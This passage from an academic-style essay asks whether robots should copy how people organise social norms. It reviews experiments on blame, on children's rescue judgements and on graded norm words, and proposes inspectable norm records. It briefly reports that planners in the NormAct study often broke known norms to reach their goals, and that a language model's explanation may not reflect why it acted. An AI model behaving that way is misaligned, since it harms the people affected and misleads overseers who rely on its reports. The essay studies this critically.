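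Studies of other situations show no simple rule for how people want robots to differ from humans. In *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people blamed agents more for breaking norms than for following them, and the difference was no larger for humans than for machines. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight rescue experiments with 3,752 participants, in which people judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. Chen and Xie also cite a study on sharing out scarce resources, in which people were more likely to want an AI system than a human to put fairness above the total benefit.

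Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, studied how preschoolers in Changsha, China, judge humans and robots. In the first study, 36 children saw a vehicle heading towards either humans or robots and could divert it towards others of the same kind. Some characters had followed everyday rules, such as waiting in line, and others had broken them. The children thought it much more appropriate to save rule-followers, and rated humans and robots about equally.

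In the second study, 38 other children judged characters who had protected people or hurt them. They again rated saving well-behaved humans and robots about equally. But they thought it slightly more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot (average ratings of about 2.1 and 1.8 on a seven-point scale).

These results suggest that children hold robots to the norm of queuing much as they do people, while giving human lives some extra protection. But the difference between the two studies was not statistically significant. The children were also choosing whom to save, so the studies provide little evidence of what children think a robot itself must do in a moral emergency.

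Even if people have separate norms for robots, those norms could still differ in type and strength and depend on context. Malle and colleagues count the machine's role as part of the context, and a robot's norms could differ from a person's much as a waiter's differ from a customer's. Separate norms would therefore change the content of the robot's norms but not the form they need. They would also be a reason not to learn the norms from blame alone.

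Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that humans should make certain decisions because machines lack conscious experience, which matters for relationships and responsibility. The robot could have a norm for this too, requiring it to hand such decisions to the librarian.

### How definite the structure is

The structure of norms may vary between communities. Most of the experiments on how people hold norms used American participants and English phrases such as "frowned upon". Speakers of another language might not share the four or five levels of strength that Malle found in English. The survey of 90 societies compared which behaviours people find appropriate, but not whether they grade or recall norms in the same way. Komatsu and colleagues' comparison with Japan concerned blame rather than the structure of norms.

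Some of the structure may also come from the questions researchers ask. In one study that Malle describes in the 2021 review, 65% of people said it was permissible to divert a trolley, so about 35% should think it wrong. But when other participants learned that someone had diverted it, 49% called the decision morally wrong. Other researchers found little difference between ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle suggests that they missed the differences because they asked only about completed actions and used rating scales for every question.

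Chen and Xie's results also conflict with a basic rule of deontic logic, that whatever is required is permitted. Of the 333 people who said diverting the train was impermissible, 89 also said it should happen. They may have thought, as Ross would, that a duty to save lives can outweigh a prohibition without removing it. If so, a robot that inferred "permitted" from "required" would overlook a prohibition that over a quarter of this group thought still applied.

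Estimates of how specific norms are to a context also depend on the method. In Malle and colleagues' early research, 95% of the prescriptions people listed were unique to one scene. The later experiment with photographs gave a lower figure, and people accepted many prescriptions from other scenes when asked only whether a norm applied.

Even the evidence that norms have degrees of strength is mixed. Malle reports that in a billion-word collection of American English, "bad" appeared 216 times as often in phrases of degree, such as "pretty bad", as in all-or-nothing uses. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. Malle concludes that most norm judgements seem to be all-or-nothing, which appears to conflict with the earlier finding that people rank norm words by strength.

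The two findings are compatible if norm words work like shirt sizes. A shirt either is or isn't a medium, but the sizes still have an order. The robot could then store one of a few ordered levels for each norm and would not need a number between 0 and 1.

These problems affect some claims about structure more than others. People clearly distinguish what is required from what is forbidden, take some norms more seriously than others, behave differently in a library and at a party, and accept exceptions. Many kinds of study and everyday life provide evidence for this. It is much less clear whether people arrange norms in their minds as a list, a network, a grammar or patterns to complete.

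Researchers have changed their proposals about how people's norms are organised. In 2015 Malle and Scheutz proposed a flexible hierarchy, with concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, below principles, such as being polite to the elderly, and principles below values, such as respect. The order changes slightly with each context. By 2019 Malle and colleagues were proposing a network with a core and a periphery. The two structures could be combined, but there is little direct evidence for either.

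### Matching behaviour or matching structure

The third premise is hard to deny if "structure" means the distinctions people make, since a robot that could not tell a requirement from a prohibition would constantly misapply norms. But the premise is doubtful if "structure" means how norms are arranged in people's minds, because a machine might apply the same norms using a different arrangement, just as a calculator gets the same answers as a schoolchild by a different method.

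Language models are the best evidence that a machine can judge norms well without organising them as people do, or at least without a hand-written list of rules. GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour better than any individual participant did. Leibo and colleagues recall a 2016 example in which a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones for their owners. Researchers expected such common-sense limits to be hard to specify, but a language model can already predict that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone.

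Leibo and colleagues add that when these systems fail, they seem to forget their role rather than to be indifferent to side effects. The *NormAct* results fit this less well, because the planners often broke a norm to reach their goal, which looks a lot like indifference to side effects. But the planners' failure to act on norms they knew is no reason to think that organising norms as people do would help.

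Malle and colleagues also argue that a system that knows only the best action cannot recognise or explain a conflict between norms. Suppose the robot gives each action a single score. When a reader collapses, shouting might get 10 points for bringing help and lose 1 for disturbing people, for a total of 9. Shouting a greeting across a noisy party might also get 9, without losing any points.

A robot that stored only the totals would treat the two shouts alike. It could not apologise to the readers for the noise, and would have no reason to call for help by radio next time. A robot that kept the 10 and the 1 separate could do both. But a plain list of norms would be enough for this, so the argument is a good reason to represent norms separately, but not to arrange them as people do.

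In 2019 the argument mainly concerned systems that learned from rewards or by observing behaviour, which could not state what they had learned. Language models also learn from examples, but they can state the norm of being quiet and explain that it conflicts with the duty to get help. So designers no longer have to write norms into a machine for it to be able to state them.

It is harder to know whether a model's explanation gives the real cause of its action. A model might shout because people in its training text shout in emergencies, and then cite the duty to help because a person would. Suppose the robot says it whispers to avoid disturbing readers. The library could test this by asking it to read a label aloud in an empty reading room and in a crowded map room. If it whispers only in the reading room, its explanation is probably wrong, and it has probably linked whispering to the kind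 of room rather than to the people in it.

People's explanations can also be wrong, and many people cannot say why they approve of the action in one trolley case but not in another. But a librarian has long experience of other people and can usually guess what a human colleague will do next. The librarian has much less experience of robots, so a false explanation from a robot is more likely to mislead.

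### Three conclusions of different strength

The argument could support three conclusions: that designers should copy the human organisation of norms, that they should make a machine's behaviour match people's, or that they should make its norms inspectable in human terms. All three require the weaker form of the first premise, that machines should follow people's norms by default, but they differ in which other premises they require.

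| Conclusion | What must be true of human norms | What must be true of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the human organisation | People share one arrangement, and researchers know what it is | Machines with a different arrangement misapply norms or cannot explain themselves |
| Match the behaviour | People draw the same distinctions of type, strength, context and exception | Nothing about how they store norms |
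| Make norms inspectable | People draw these distinctions and can recognise them when they see them | Machines need readable norms that guide their actions in order to explain themselves and accept correction |

Malle and colleagues want designers to replicate properties of human norms, including their organisation as networks, but admit that little is known about how those networks are organised. A robot built this way might make mistakes that resemble people's, which would be an advantage. For example, people would not be very surprised if it whispered in a bookshop that looked like a library.

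But a machine that copied the human organisation of norms would also copy human weaknesses. People keep a suitable distance from strangers without being able to say what that distance is, and a faithful copy might be no better at stating the norms it follows. So copying the human organisation would not by itself make it possible to inspect a machine's norms.

Matching behaviour is a more modest aim, but designers still have to decide whose behaviour to match. If people want robots to act differently from humans, a robot shouldn't perfectly imitate a human visitor. Perfect imitation would also copy sexist habits, such as asking women to clear the cups.

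Testing has limits too. A robot that failed in 0.3% of situations would still have about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests in a row. If it met 200 such situations a day, it would fail about four times a week. The tests would be even weaker evidence of how it would behave in situations unlike those in the sample. Malle and Scheutz hold that moral competence takes more than imitating behaviour that conforms to norms. This matters in practice because a robot that has only learned to imitate may have nothing to guide it in an unfamiliar case.

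A machine's norms can be inspectable regardless of how people store their own. The robot might hold the food rule as a record of where it applies, how strong it is, who can lift it, what it protects and when other considerations outweigh it. The librarian could read and correct this record, but the correction would only work if it changed what the robot did. A language model could store most of its knowledge in another form, as long as records like this one controlled its actions.

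Not every norm will be easy to write as a record. The robot could still show an implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone, as a distance in centimetres, which would be more exact than most people could be. It might have to show a norm about tone of voice through recorded examples. Records would also make unfair norms easier to catch, since a librarian who found "ask a woman to clear the cups" among them could delete it.
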